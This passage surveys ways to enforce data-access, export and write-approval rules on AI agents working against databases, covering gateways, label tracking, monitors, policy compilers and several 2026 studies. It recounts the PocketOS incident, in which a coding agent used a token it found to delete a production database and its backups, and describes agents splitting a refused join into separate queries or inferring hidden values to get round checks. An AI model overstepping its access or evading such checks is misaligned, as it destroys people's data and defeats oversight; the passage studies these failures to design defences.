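The models that wrote to the database mostly did so to store intermediate results. GPT-5.6 more often kept them inside a single query. DeepSeek created a temporary table in one task, but the tool opened a new connection for each call, so the table was gone by the next call. DeepSeek identified the cause and switched to permanent tables, then used twelve statements to solve a set of equations. Sonnet 5 also created a permanent table in one task. Both models gave the wrong answer. Ye notes that keeping the connection open would probably have prevented both changes to the database.

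The program that checked the queries never had to block a write, because no agent with the rules attempted one. The experiment shows that these models followed the rules, but not that the program would have stopped one that didn't. Ye separately confirmed, on a copy of the database, that the program refuses each type of forbidden statement. The difference between agents with and without the rules is statistically clear for GLM, but too few tasks were affected to be sure about DeepSeek or Sonnet 5 individually. The agents with the rules also had different tools and instructions, which may have contributed to the result. Because no task needed a write, the experiment doesn't show how agents behave when some changes are allowed and others need approval.

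### The PocketOS deletion

On April 24, 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. According to Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given*, the agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It deleted the database and its backups with a single request to Railway, the company's cloud provider. Rental companies lost reservations, and some couldn't find records for customers who had come to pick up cars.

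The agent had been working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* gives the account of the founder, Jer Crane. The agent had a problem with its credentials and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it could also be used to delete volumes. Railway did not ask for confirmation. It also kept the backups on the same volume, and Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that the most recent other restore point was months old.

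When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. It also quoted an instruction not to run destructive git commands (git manages versions of code) unless the user asked for them. Neither is good evidence of why it acted, because the instruction didn't mention storage volumes and the agent wrote its explanation after the deletion. But the case shows the weakness of relying on instructions. An approval step that identified the volume as production data would have given a person the chance to stop the deletion.

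A gate in front of the database would not have helped, because the agent sent its request directly to the cloud provider and used no SQL. To prevent this, an organisation has to keep such tokens out of the agent's reach. Jarmak recommends testing that the agent's normal account cannot make a forbidden change, and that an account with temporary permission can make the approved change but not a similar destructive one. No account available to the agent should be able to delete the backups.

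Railway later recovered the data. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but deletions requested by programs took effect immediately. Railway has since applied the delay to both. A delay like this is useful alongside approval because someone can still reverse a mistake the reviewer missed.

### Reviewers who approve by reflex

An approval protects the data only if the reviewer reads the proposal. Jarmak argues that a stream of nearly identical requests trains people to approve them automatically, but gives no measurements of how often this happens.

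Two studies that Jarmak cites provide indirect evidence. Perry and colleagues (2023) found that people using an AI coding assistant wrote less secure code while believing it was more secure. Those who trusted the assistant less produced fewer vulnerabilities. Tang and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 sessions with coding agents and found that 91.49% of the visible corrections required the user to step in explicitly. They couldn't count cases where users accepted a false claim without noticing. Neither study tested people who approve database changes, so the rate of careless approvals in a hospital could be much higher or lower than these results suggest.

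Jarmak proposes asking for approval of meaningful decisions instead of every small operation. One approval could cover a fixed series of steps, while deletions and changes to access rights would still need separate decisions. In the hospital, a rule could approve marking an invoice as paid when a matching bank payment exists, leaving finance staff more time for waivers. The hospital could also test reviewers by occasionally giving them faulty proposals, which the gate would never run even if approved, and recording how often they reject them.

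## Violations spread over several steps

An agent can break a rule even though every step it took passed its own check. Suppose the gate has refused the manager's join of diagnoses and unpaid bills. The agent then splits the work:

```
diagnoses = run_sql("SELECT patient_id, code FROM Clinical.Diagnoses")
invoices  = run_sql("SELECT patient_id, amount FROM Billing.Invoices
                     WHERE status = 'unpaid'")
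result    = diagnoses.merge(invoices, on="patient_id")
```

Each query reads only one domain, and the manager's account is allowed to run both. The last line is an ordinary Python command that matches rows by patient number outside the database, linking patient 102's depression to the debt of 250. Many agents have the tools to do this. In Argo-Bench, for example, Tomitsuka and colleagues give their reference agent a read-only SQL tool and a Python interpreter that keeps loaded data between calls.

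Data can also lose its label between steps. For example, an agent pastes diagnosis codes into a spreadsheet labeled Billing, which contains invoice totals. The next day, another agent sends the spreadsheet to the partner's bucket. The gate allows the export because the partner may receive Billing data.

Data flow control can't follow rows after they leave the database, because the database no longer tracks their provenance. Ang and colleagues argue that a policy should apply the same way whether data moves through SQL, Python, files or prompts, a property they call representation invariance. This is a research goal, and DAPLab leaves rules about whole tasks to future work.

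### A record that only grows

To catch both violations, the gate has to remember what the agent has already received. It can keep two sets for each session, meaning one run of the agent on one task:

- *T* contains the domains behind everything the session has received.
- *P* contains the domains from which it has received data about individual patients.

FactGate also keeps a record for a whole task, but it counts facts against a budget, whereas this record holds only labels. In pseudocode:

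```
start:  T = {}, P = {}

read(q):
    newT = T + labels(q)
    newP = P
    if q returns or selects individual patients:
        newP = P + labels(q)
    if newP contains both Clinical and Billing: REFUSE
    run q;  T = newT;  P = newP

save or send(item, sink):
    if the sink may not receive every domain in T: REFUSE
    carry it out, and add T and P to the item's labels

open(file):
    as for read, using the T and P stored with the file
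```

Here is how the sets change over two sessions. The report bucket may receive Clinical and Billing data, and the partner's bucket may receive only Billing data.

| Step | *T* afterwards | *P* afterwards | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Read the total of unpaid invoices | Billing | none | allow |
| 2. Send the total to the partner | Billing | none | allow |
| 3. Read patient_id and code from Clinical.Diagnoses | Billing, Clinical | Clinical | allow |
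| 4. Add the codes to a spreadsheet in the report bucket | Billing, Clinical | Clinical | allow |
| 5. Read patient_id and amount from Billing.Invoices | Billing, Clinical | Clinical | refuse |
| 6. Send the public price list to the partner | Billing, Clinical | Clinical | refuse |
| *New session* | none | none | |
| 7. Open the spreadsheet | Billing, Clinical | Clinical | allow |
| 8. Send it to the partner | Billing, Clinical | Clinical | refuse |

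The refusal at step 5 prevents the merge in Python, because the agent never holds both lists. The gate would also refuse a query for the invoices of patient 102 alone, even if the agent had typed the number in by hand. At step 4, the spreadsheet takes on the session's labels, so the gate can still stop the export in a later session.

Neither set ever shrinks, so each step can only reduce what the agent may do next. The order of the steps therefore matters. If step 2 had come after step 3, the gate would have refused it. The Chinese Wall model also bases access on what somebody has already read, but this record still allows totals from both domains. As in that model, *P* should cover all of the manager's sessions.

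The sketch leaves out consent. The gate could limit the query in step 5 to patients in Consents instead of refusing it. A merge could then match only people who had agreed, so the gate wouldn't need to add Billing to *P*. SPA needs no record because it checks a complete plan before any step runs, but many data agents choose their next query only after reading the last result.

### Which rules a monitor can enforce

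Fred Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules a program can enforce by watching another program's steps and stopping it before a violation. Such a monitor has the steps taken so far. It doesn't have the steps to come, or the steps the program would have taken with different data. It can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions:

1. The monitor can judge each run separately, without comparing it with other possible runs.
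2. Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can repair it.
3. Every violation occurs after a finite number of steps.

Rules of this kind are called safety properties. If a run *r* breaks such a rule, there is a step *i* such that every run beginning with the first *i* steps of *r* also breaks it.

Fred Schneider's first example is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs two states, "no file read" and "file read", and blocks all sends in the second. The export rule works the same way. Once the session record shows that the session has read Clinical data, the system blocks transfers to the partner. The write rule is also a safety property, because a change without an earlier approval breaks it at a definite step.

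A rule that every approved correction must eventually reach the invoices is not a safety property, because there is always time left to comply. A rule that staff must delete copies of diagnoses within 30 days can be violated at a definite moment, but the gate can't enforce it by stopping the agent, because the deadline passes anyway. Fred Schneider makes the same point about a guarantee that nobody waits longer than a set number of seconds for a resource.

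The export rule in its exact form, "nothing derived from Clinical data", fails the first condition. If the agent sends the partner the word "yes", whether this reveals patient 102's diagnosis depends on what the agent would have sent had the diagnosis been different, and a single run can't show that. Fred Schneider notes that monitors said to prevent such flows actually enforce a stricter rule, which also forbids some harmless runs. The refusal to send the price list at step 6 is an example. Better programming of the monitor alone therefore can't remove all over-blocking.

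Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, applies this result to gates that control irreversible actions. One of Ray's examples is the rule that every payment must eventually be confirmed. A program can enforce this rule if it can hold a payment until the confirmation arrives. A gate that must allow or block the payment immediately can't, because a payment it allows can't be undone and might never be confirmed, while one it blocks might have been confirmed later.

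Ray also distinguishes rules that a program can check exactly, such as a daily spending cap, from rules that need a fallible judgement, such as whether an e-mail contains personal data. Labels let a program check the hospital's export rule exactly, but only if the labels are correct.

Rules that depend on history are easy to get wrong. *Tether* (2026) describes a policy engine whose test policy has 24 rules, plus many allowlists and exemptions. To check such a policy, a language model tries to write a proof that no sequence of permitted steps can violate a stated condition, and the proof checker Lean checks the proof. The model can also propose a sequence that would violate the condition.

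The proof works by induction. For the hospital, the condition could be that *P* never contains both Clinical and Billing. It holds at the start because *P* is empty. Only reading and opening can add to *P*, and both fail if *P* would then contain the two domains, so the condition holds after every step. The proof doesn't show that the labels are correct or that every read goes through the gate.

### Combining tool policies before the session

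*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Chris Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) presents the Dynamic Security Control Compositor, which starts its checks before the agent acts. Each tool has a policy that specifies the highest sensitivity of data it handles, whether those data may leave the organisation, and where in the network the tool may run. For a planned session, the Compositor takes the highest sensitivity among the tools, applies any ban on data leaving the organisation to all of them, and allows only the network zones they all share.

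The check has to cover the whole set of tools, because checking them in pairs can miss a conflict. If one tool may run only in zones A and B, another only in B and C, and a third only in A and C, each pair shares a zone, but no zone allows all three.

During the session, the Compositor tracks the sensitivity *C* of the data the agent has read and a mark *φ*, which is 1 if any of them must stay inside the organisation. When the agent reads data with level *c* and mark *f*, the record becomes

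*C* ← max(*C*, *c*), *φ* ← max(*φ*, *f*)

In one example, an agent reads public documents and product prices, then successfully queries employee salaries, which are Confidential and may not be exported. When the agent next tries to upload a file to a cloud service, the Compositor blocks the upload and ends the session.

The Compositor has two modes. In the default clearance mode, every tool must be cleared for the most sensitive level in the session. Taint mode drops this requirement but still keeps sensitive data away from tools that send data out. Chris Schneider and colleagues tried all pairs and triples of 16 policies, which covered 32 tools:

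| Mode | Pairs blocked | Triples blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clearance | 79.2% | 95.5% |
| Taint | 42.5% | 60.5% |

These figures cover one catalogue of tools and don't measure the share of attacks stopped or useful work lost. In clearance mode, the clearance check rejected 91 of the 95 blocked pairs. Taint mode allows 44 of those 91, so the clearance check was the only obstacle to them. The e-mail policy couldn't be combined with any other.

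The salary example also shows that the two stages conflict. The catalogue rates its database tool as Confidential whatever the tool reads, and both modes forbid a session that combines a Confidential tool with one that sends data out, so the Compositor would have refused the session before it began. It would also have refused another example, in which an agent queries public product data and posts a summary to the chat service Slack. The record kept during the session is precise enough to allow this harmless task, but the first stage would already have blocked it.

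The single sensitivity scale is also a problem for the hospital. If Clinical and Billing are both labelled Confidential, an agent may read both in one session and merge them. The Compositor could help with the export rule, but the join rule needs labels that identify each domain.

### Judging the whole path

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) defines a policy as a function of the agent's identity, its steps so far, the step it proposes, and a record shared by all the organisation's agents. The function returns a number from 0 to 1, meant as the probability that the proposed step would violate the policy. Access control is the special case that ignores the earlier steps. For most policies, the gate needs only a short summary of those steps, such as the highest sensitivity so far and whether somebody has given an approval.

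The gate uses the shared record to detect violations that involve several agents. In one example, a bank has one agent that advises on deals and another that trades. The advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then delegates a task to the trading agent, whose reply may contain related information. Each agent has stayed within its permissions, so the gate can detect the breach only by checking both agents' histories.

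If several policies apply, the gate combines their scores:

*v* = 1 − (1 − *π*₁)(1 − *π*₂)…(1 − *πₙ*)

Two policies that each return 0.5 give a combined score of 0.75, so the gate could block a step that neither policy would have blocked alone. The hospital's three rules avoid this because they need only the values 0 and 1.

Kaptein and colleagues report no experiments, and the scores in the software they describe are severity ratings, not measured probabilities. They also acknowledge that when an agent runs a model-written script as one step, the policy has the script's input and output but no record of what happened inside. A single script could fetch diagnoses and invoices and merge them. The session record still works if the script's queries pass through the database gate, but not if the script reaches the data another way. Kaptein and colleagues suggest running scripts in a closed environment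 that reports each system call as a separate step.

Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Policy Violations*, look at business workflows in which every step meets its own requirements but the whole breaks a policy. They distinguish four types, each with its own repair:

| Type | Example | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold laundering | An insurer's check passes a customer with $210,000 of past losses, because the limit is $250,000. A later document adds $75,000, and nothing checks again. | Repeat the check on the final amount |
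| Cumulative sum | An agent makes three purchases of $90 in a day. Each is below the limit of $100, but together they exceed the daily limit of $250. | Add a check on the total |
| Authority creep | An application has four problems, and three or more require a senior decision. Successive steps dismiss three of them as duplicates or trifles. | Trace the count back to the original evidence |
| Context collapse | Each summary leaves out a little more, until the reviewer has one of the five important facts. | Decide again from the original documents |

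The spreadsheet that lost its Clinical label is most like context collapse, because the check covered only the latest version, not the sources. Kurady and colleagues therefore recommend recalculating from the original records. This works only if the organisation keeps those records. If a step deletes the data it has set aside, no later check can find the violation.

Their paper offers definitions and a design but no measurements. Chris Schneider and colleagues cite a test that gives some evidence of how common such violations are. Jiangrong Wu and colleagues searched 20 open-source agent applications for security flaws and confirmed 365, of which 302 needed more than one tool. Existing runtime monitors give guarantees for only one step or a short sequence, according to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026).

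### Following data inside scripts

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) moves the check into the kernel, the core of the operating system, so that it also covers actions inside scripts. A program needs the kernel to open a file, start another program or use the network, whether the agent runs the program directly or through a script. ActPlane attaches labels to processes (running programs), files and network addresses. A process that reads a labelled file receives the label and passes it on to the files it writes and the programs it starts. If the process then tries to connect to an outside address, a rule can block the connection.

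The test used 38 rules from real software projects, with five simulated runs for each. The agent complied in two of the five runs and in the others broke the rule directly, through a script, or through a command hidden in another file. A violation counted as resolved only if the agent went on to comply. ActPlane reached the right outcome in 75.8% of the 190 runs. Three methods that check prompts or tool calls did so in 45.3% to 48.9% of runs and missed nearly all the hidden violations.

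Part of this advantage came from telling the agent what it had done wrong. Without explanations, ActPlane detected almost as many violations (75.4%, down from 77.2%). But the agent then complied in only 31.4% of those cases, down from 97.7%, and the overall score fell to 53.7%. ActPlane also wrongly interfered with 18 of the 76 compliant runs, nearly always because a language model had written a rule too broadly.

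ActPlane slowed a replay of an agent's work by 1.9%. The largest slowdown was 8.4%, when compiling the Linux kernel, which involves far more work with files and processes. Both slowdowns are small enough for everyday use.

In a second test with 361 workplace tasks, an unprotected agent did something unsafe in 106. ActPlane stopped 78 of these. Some of the other 28 involved changes inside a service, such as a database, which ActPlane can't observe. The hospital would have the same problem with reads. The kernel can detect that a Python process has received data from the database, but not which table the data came from, so the database gate would have to supply the labels. Even then, each label covers a whole process, so once a Python program has loaded diagnoses, everything it writes counts as Clinical.

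### When harmless work is blocked

The price list at step 6 contains no clinical data, but the agent can't send it because it read some diagnoses earlier. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) calls this label creep, and others call it over-tainting. Chris Schneider and colleagues defend strict blocking because an organisation can correct a wrong refusal but can't undo a leak. That is a good argument for a strict default, but the hospital still needs a way to send the price list.

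One way is to separate the work, for example by having the hospital send the price list from a session that never reads diagnoses. ActPlane similarly lets a fresh process start without the accumulated labels. Separation works well for tasks that staff can plan, but less well when an agent discovers halfway through that it needs clinical data.

The alternative is to track more finely which inputs influenced each output and drop the labels of the other inputs. *Sightline* (2026) does this by estimating which inputs reached a model's tool call. With an agent based on the open model Qwen3-8B, it removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels but missed a real flow in 3.9% of episodes.

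*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) compares a finer tracker, NeuroTaint, with FIDES, which tracks labels at the level of tool calls:

| Scenarios | NeuroTaint flagged | FIDES flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 140 in which the data didn't flow | 1 | 94 |
| 30 real flows between sessions or agents | 28 | 5 |
| 14 harmless cases with several sources or overlapping topics | 14 | 9 |

In the first two groups, NeuroTaint blocked less of the harmless work and found more real flows. Results from the last group suggest that it can mistake similar content for copied content. In the hospital, it might treat a public leaflet about depression as if it came from the diagnoses.

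For the export rule, the hospital should prefer separate sessions, because they don't depend on estimating what influenced a model. Finer tracking could still help identify which refusals a person should review. The hospital should measure how much work the gate stops while it is switched on. Logs from sessions without a gate may not predict this because, as Ray points out, blocking changes what an agent tries next.

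### Subtracting two permitted totals

Label tracking doesn't determine what someone can infer by combining several permitted answers, as in the travel-cost example from Ang and colleagues. The same kind of inference is possible with the hospital's HR data. Suppose the group has 200 employees and allows salary totals only if they cover at least ten people. The agent asks for the total of all 200 salaries and receives 9,000,000. It then asks for the total without employee 101 and receives 8,952,000. The difference, 48,000, is that employee's salary.

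Both answers are labeled HR and meet the minimum group size. The second query doesn't change the session record. A gate that blocked the second query because of its label would also have to block every other salary total.

The gate could record which people each total covered and refuse a total if its group differs from an earlier one by fewer than ten people. But an agent can get round this with three totals. Suppose it asks for the total salary of all 200 employees, of employees 1 to 100, and of employees 102 to 200. Any two of these groups differ by at least 100 people, yet subtracting the second and third totals from the first gives the salary of employee 101.

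A complete check has to consider all the totals together. Write each total as a list *a* of 200 numbers, with 1 for each person it covers and 0 for everyone else. Let *e* be the list with a 1 only for employee 101. If nothing else is known about the salaries, the totals reveal that employee's salary exactly when there are numbers *c*₁, …, *cₙ* such that

*e* = *c*₁*a*₁ + … + *cₙaₙ*

In the example, the numbers are 1, −1 and −1. A monitor could enforce this rule because a violation occurs at a definite step, when the gate releases the last total needed. The monitor would have to record who is counted in every released total, including those released to other users, because two managers could compare their answers. It would miss inferences that rely on outside knowledge, such as a salary somebody learned from a colleague.

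## Where the check is placed and what it costs

A hospital that has written its three rules must decide where to check them. It could state them in the agent's prompt, have a second model judge each step, run a gateway between the agent and its tools, or have the database check them. These options differ in what information the check can use and how easily an agent can get around it.

| Place | Information available | Main gaps | Ways around it |
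| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's prompt | The rules, the request and whatever the agent has read | Nothing stops a call that breaks a rule | The agent ignores or misreads the rule |
| A second model as judge | Whatever the software passes to it, such as a proposed query or a finished answer | The stored rows behind a result; verdicts can vary | Any call that runs before the verdict |
| A gateway in front of the tools | Each call, its destination and its response | What a function or script does behind a tool | Another password, token or network route |
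| The database | The full query, the schema and the stored rows | Where the result goes next; who is asking, if agents share an account | Copies outside the database; administrator accounts |

The database is the best place for the consent exception in the join rule, because the exception depends on individual rows. The export rule needs a gateway, since the database has no record of what happens to a result after it leaves. A gateway can also hold writes for approval, but only if the agent has no other route to the data, such as the token the PocketOS agent found. The hospital should therefore keep the database password inside the gateway and block direct connections from the agent's machine.

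### Several agents on one database account

Suppose the finance manager's agent and a clinical analyst's agent both connect to the database as `agent_service`. That account needs every permission that either agent needs, so each agent gets the other's permissions too. Row-level security doesn't separate them if its filter depends on the account name, which both agents share. The database log records `agent_service` for every query, so a history of who has read what would mix the two people's queries.

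Separate accounts solve this for a few agents. With many users, software often keeps one shared account and puts the user's name in a session setting, which the row-level filter reads. But an agent that is allowed to run any SQL could change the setting to another user's name. The gateway therefore has to set the name itself, reject statements that alter it, and reset it before another user's query uses the same connection.

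The user's name alone isn't enough either, because the hospital may want to let a manager read something but not let the manager's agent read it. At Meta, Mangtani and colleagues add an agent identifier to the user's credential and send it with every request. A rule can then depend on the person, the agent, the sensitivity of the data and the environment in which the agent runs. The system can allow the request, return only totals, remove sensitive parts or refuse. They say attribution across all of Meta's systems is unfinished.

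### A gateway where agents' rules can only restrict

*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway with two layers of rules, written in the policy language Cedar. The data owner's policy sets the most any agent may do. An agent's builder can add a second policy for that agent, which can only remove permissions. The platform attaches the agent's identity outside the part of the call that the agent writes, so the agent can't escape its policy by giving another name.

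For the hospital's invoices, the two policies might combine like this:

| Part of the policy | Owner's policy | Agent's policy | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision | allow | hold for approval | hold for approval |
| Rows | invoices from 2026 | unpaid invoices | unpaid invoices from 2026 |
| Columns | patient_id, amount, status | amount, status, notes | amount, status |
| Maximum rows | 1,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |

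The gateway takes the stricter decision, requires both row conditions, keeps only the columns on both lists and applies the lower cap. If *A(S)* is the set of exchanges that the owner's policy *S* allows, and *A(S, P)* is the set that remains after adding an agent's policy *P*, then

*A(S, P)* ⊆ *A(S)*

Millstone and colleagues prove this for their model. The order of the rules does not affect the result, and the database account's own permissions set a further limit.

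Before a call runs, the gateway can refuse it, hold it or narrow the query. It can also remove rows and columns from the response, or mask text, before the agent receives it. Filtering the response matters because a record the agent is allowed to read can still contain columns it should not see.

The proof doesn't help if the owner's policy is wrong. The gateway also needs an exact description of what each tool accepts and returns, which is often missing. In a 2026 count that Millstone and colleagues cite, only 234 of 1,856 tools on 100 popular open-source servers declared the structure of their output.

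### Prompt rules and a reviewing model against the gateway

To compare these options, Millstone and colleagues gave agents 71 tasks in simulated versions of Jira, which tracks work on projects, and ServiceNow, which handles IT requests. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, for a total of 3,621 trials. A trial failed if protected data reached the agent, an exact protected value appeared in its answer, or a forbidden change took effect.

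| Share of trials, four models | No rules | Six rules in the prompt | The same prompt plus the gateway |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failed | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data reached the agent | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value in the answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change took effect | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Agent did the requested task | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Agent did it without a failure or disclosure | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

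The prompt made the agents more discreet in their answers but barely changed what they received. In Ye's payments experiment, by contrast, agents followed a stated ban on writes every time, probably because they only had to refrain from an action they didn't need. An agent that opens a permitted Jira record gets the whole record, including the protected column, even if it is willing to comply.

The tasks came in families of similar scenarios. With each family weighted equally, adding the gateway to the prompt reduced failures by 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9).

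In another arm of the experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed each message from the Sonnet agent. This arm failed in 58.6% of trials because Haiku read the messages only after the tools had returned data or made changes. It also needed 930 extra model calls. This is evidence against reviewing messages, but a judge that approved each tool call before it ran could have prevented some of the failures.

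The drop in task completion from 79.1% to 60.9% overstates the harm to ordinary work. Twelve of the 71 tasks asked for something the gateway was supposed to refuse or hold, and the scoring counted all of them as incomplete. With the gateway, the completion rate was 71.7% on the 54 tasks where it narrowed the exchange and 90.0% on the five it left unchanged. Five tasks are too few to estimate how much harmless work such a gateway would disrupt.

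Even with the full gateway, the agent worked out a hidden e-mail address from the person's name and the organisation's usual format in four of 1,065 trials. In another trial, it filtered records by the hidden address and reported two matches for "@partner", then one each for "yara" and "singh". The hospital would have the same problem if it hid the diagnosis code but let an agent count the rows where patient_id is 102 and the code is F32. The gateway should refuse conditions that an agent writes on hidden columns but allow those that come from the hospital's own policies.

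### From a written policy to a rule

Most organisations have their rules in prose, and somebody has to turn them into a form that a gate can run. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, automate most of this in four steps:

1. A program splits the policy document into clauses.
2. A language model proposes rules for each clause, in five separate attempts.
3. A fixed program repairs or rejects faulty rules and keeps those that most attempts agree on.
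4. The program saves each rule with the sentence it came from, so that people can check it.

The model can't invent conditions. It has to choose from a closed vocabulary of predicates, which are named tests such as "the user has confirmed" or "the ticket is basic economy". A person prepares the vocabulary for each domain, and each predicate has its own small program that returns true or false. In this format, the hospital's write rule could look like this:

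```
type:      PRECONDITION
tools:     update_invoice
predicate: change_approved
clause:    "Nobody may change Billing.Invoices without
            a recorded approval of that change."
```

A precondition blocks the tool until its predicate is true, while a prohibition blocks the tool as long as its predicate is true. If a fact is missing, a precondition blocks the call but a prohibition allows it, so the compiler defaults to preconditions for confirmations and permissions.

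The checks in step 3 were necessary. An online shop's policy required the agent to authenticate each customer first. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that authenticate customers. Structural faults affected 29 of 79 proposed rules for an airline and 7 of 53 for the shop. When Yu and colleagues turned off all the checks in a separate test, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 shop rules couldn't work.

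A rule can also run as written but misstate the instruction it was compiled from. The compiler took a telephone company's instruction to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment and produced a ban on requesting payment while a bill is overdue. Yu and colleagues found the mistake by replaying the rule on recorded conversations. It would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs.

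At run time, NOMOS accepts facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, so the agent can't create an approval by claiming to have one. But the gate accepts structured records as true. If a rule allows payments to anyone in the transaction history, an attacker could become a permitted recipient by sending the customer a small payment.

Each confirmation covers one attempt. In one run, a customer confirmed a flight booking, the booking tool rejected the data format, and the agent tried again without asking for a new confirmation. The gate blocked the second attempt because the first had used up the confirmation. The agent then handed the case to a human, although it could have asked the customer again.

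Yu and colleagues tested the rules on τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, with the open model Gemma 4 26B as the agent. To avoid scoring the gate with its own rules, they counted violations with a separate set written by hand:

| Measure | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Shop, no gate | Shop, gate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changes that broke a rule | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
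| The same, if one "yes" may cover several announced changes | 36.8% | 2.6% | 13.6% | 5.3% |
| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |

The airline agent made 116 changes with the gate and 353 without it. It didn't complete fewer tasks with the gate, because many of the extra changes had spoiled the outcome. The differences in task completion aren't statistically clear for single attempts, but the gated airline agent succeeded more consistently when the same task was repeated.

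The compiled rules blocked some actions that the policies allow and missed some that they forbid. The airline's clause "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" became a rule that also blocked cabin upgrades on those flights, even though the policy allows them. For the shop, the compiler produced no rule against sending a refund to the wrong card or exchanging an item for itself. Those two omissions account for 21 of the 40 violations that remained. NOMOS allows any call that no rule covers, so a clause that the compiler misses goes unenforced without warning.

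### Model judges and fixed checks

Yu and colleagues also replaced the gate with a judge, a language model that read the whole conversation before each change. On the airline tasks, the judge did about as well as the gate, but it increased the average run time from 21.3 to 37.1 seconds and added 347 model calls over 250 runs. The gate took about 3 microseconds per decision. With a local model as the judge, the agent solved 16% of tasks in all five attempts, compared with 32% with the gate.

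In an audit of the hand-written rules, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as a judge of 159 changes and disagreed with the rules on 77. In 30 of these cases, the judge was wrong about a recorded fact. For instance, it decided that bookings made 23 hours earlier had missed a 24-hour deadline. The rules were wrong in three cases, 43 depended on how to read the policy, and one stayed unresolved. The sample deliberately included many suspected violations, so these counts don't give error rates for everyday work.

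DAPLab compared Passant, which builds the check into the query, with language models on 13 TPC-H queries. Each query ran five times under 1 to 32 simple policies, such as a limit of 30 on the average quantity. Passant was correct and orders of magnitude faster, while the models became less reliable as the number of policies grew. The models received only the query and the first 100 rows of its result, but the policies concerned the stored rows behind that result, so the comparison partly measures the effect of missing information. A language model checking the hospital's consent rule would also lack the information it needs unless it could look up each patient.

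An LLM judge can be very accurate when it has all the information it needs. In DAPLab's test of 1,000 updates, the prompt described the permitted status changes, and GPT-5.2 judged every update correctly. Passant did too, but GPT-5.2 took about a hundred times as long. Models stronger than GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 now exist and probably make fewer factual errors, but they would still need access to the stored rows, and calling a model for each update would still be slow.

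### Whether the model knows the access rule

*GROUND* (Pillai, 2026) tested how much information an agent needs to respect access limits. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 100 questions about invented car dealership data. The questions came from users with different access, such as a manager who could read only the western region. A query counted as a row security violation if it lacked the user's restriction.

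| What the model received | Row-security violations | Correct results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The table structure | 78% | 0% |
| Descriptions of the most relevant tables | 53% | 0% |
| Approved definitions of business figures | 35% | 50.0% |
| GROUND: the definitions, approved joins and the user's access rule, with up to three corrections | 0% | 95.1% |

Precise definitions of revenue and profit didn't specify who may read which dealer's figures. Only GROUND received the access rule, and its correction loop used the same checks that scored the results, so the comparison isn't a fair test of enforcement. Only 9 of the 82 questions that called for a query needed any correction, so the model mostly complied on its first try. Pillai didn't test the access rule without the checks, so the study can't show how many violations the checks themselves prevented.

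The pattern held on 40 questions about real US vehicle-safety complaints, for which Pillai wrote the correct answers by hand. The three simpler systems violated row security on 25% to 33% of questions, while GROUND never did. In July 2026, Pillai repeated the test with Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.2 and Llama 3.3 70B, and GROUND again had no violations in three runs with each model. But GROUND didn't make weak models accurate, and Llama got only 25% of results right on a harder set of questions.

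On the dealership questions, GROUND used five times as many tokens as the simplest system and took 1.3 times as long. Its checks match patterns in the SQL, so they could miss a disguised violation. With row-level security, the database adds the restriction itself, whatever SQL the model writes.

### How the database applies a rule

A row-level filter applies to every query on its table. If the hospital put a consent filter on Clinical.Diagnoses, patient 102 would disappear from ordinary case counts, even though no rule forbids those counts. Row-level security works for a rule such as "each manager may read only one region", but the join rule needs a check on the combination of tables.

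*Compliance in Databases* (Pradhan, Karthik and colleagues, 2026) measured how such filters affect speed in PostgreSQL 18.2, using about 1 GB of TPC-H data. Its policies, written with help from GPT-5, build on one another. For example, an order line was visible only if the order had high priority and the supplier had plenty of stock.

| Method | How it works | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Row-level security | The database adds the policy's condition to the query | Quick to plan, often slower to run |
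| Views | Users query a stored, filtered version of the table | Faster than row-level security on several queries, about three times slower on one |
| Query rewriting | A separate program merges the policy with the query and simplifies both | Usually the fastest to run, but two queries timed out |

Views and rewriting often took two to four times as long to plan.

An administrator may also want to hide a policy's condition inside a function, because users can sometimes infer protected values from error messages or from how the database plans a query. Hiding the condition also lets policies refer to each other in a circle without causing endless recursion. Two queries timed out under such policies until Pradhan and colleagues added indexes, which help a database find rows quickly.

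The planner can't simplify a hidden condition, which can make queries slow. In one test, the policy required both a condition and its opposite. The hidden version called its function for each of 1.5 million rows and took 55 times as long as the visible version. In another test, with extra indexes, the visible version took 5.75 or 8.62 times as long as the hidden one, depending on the order of the conditions.

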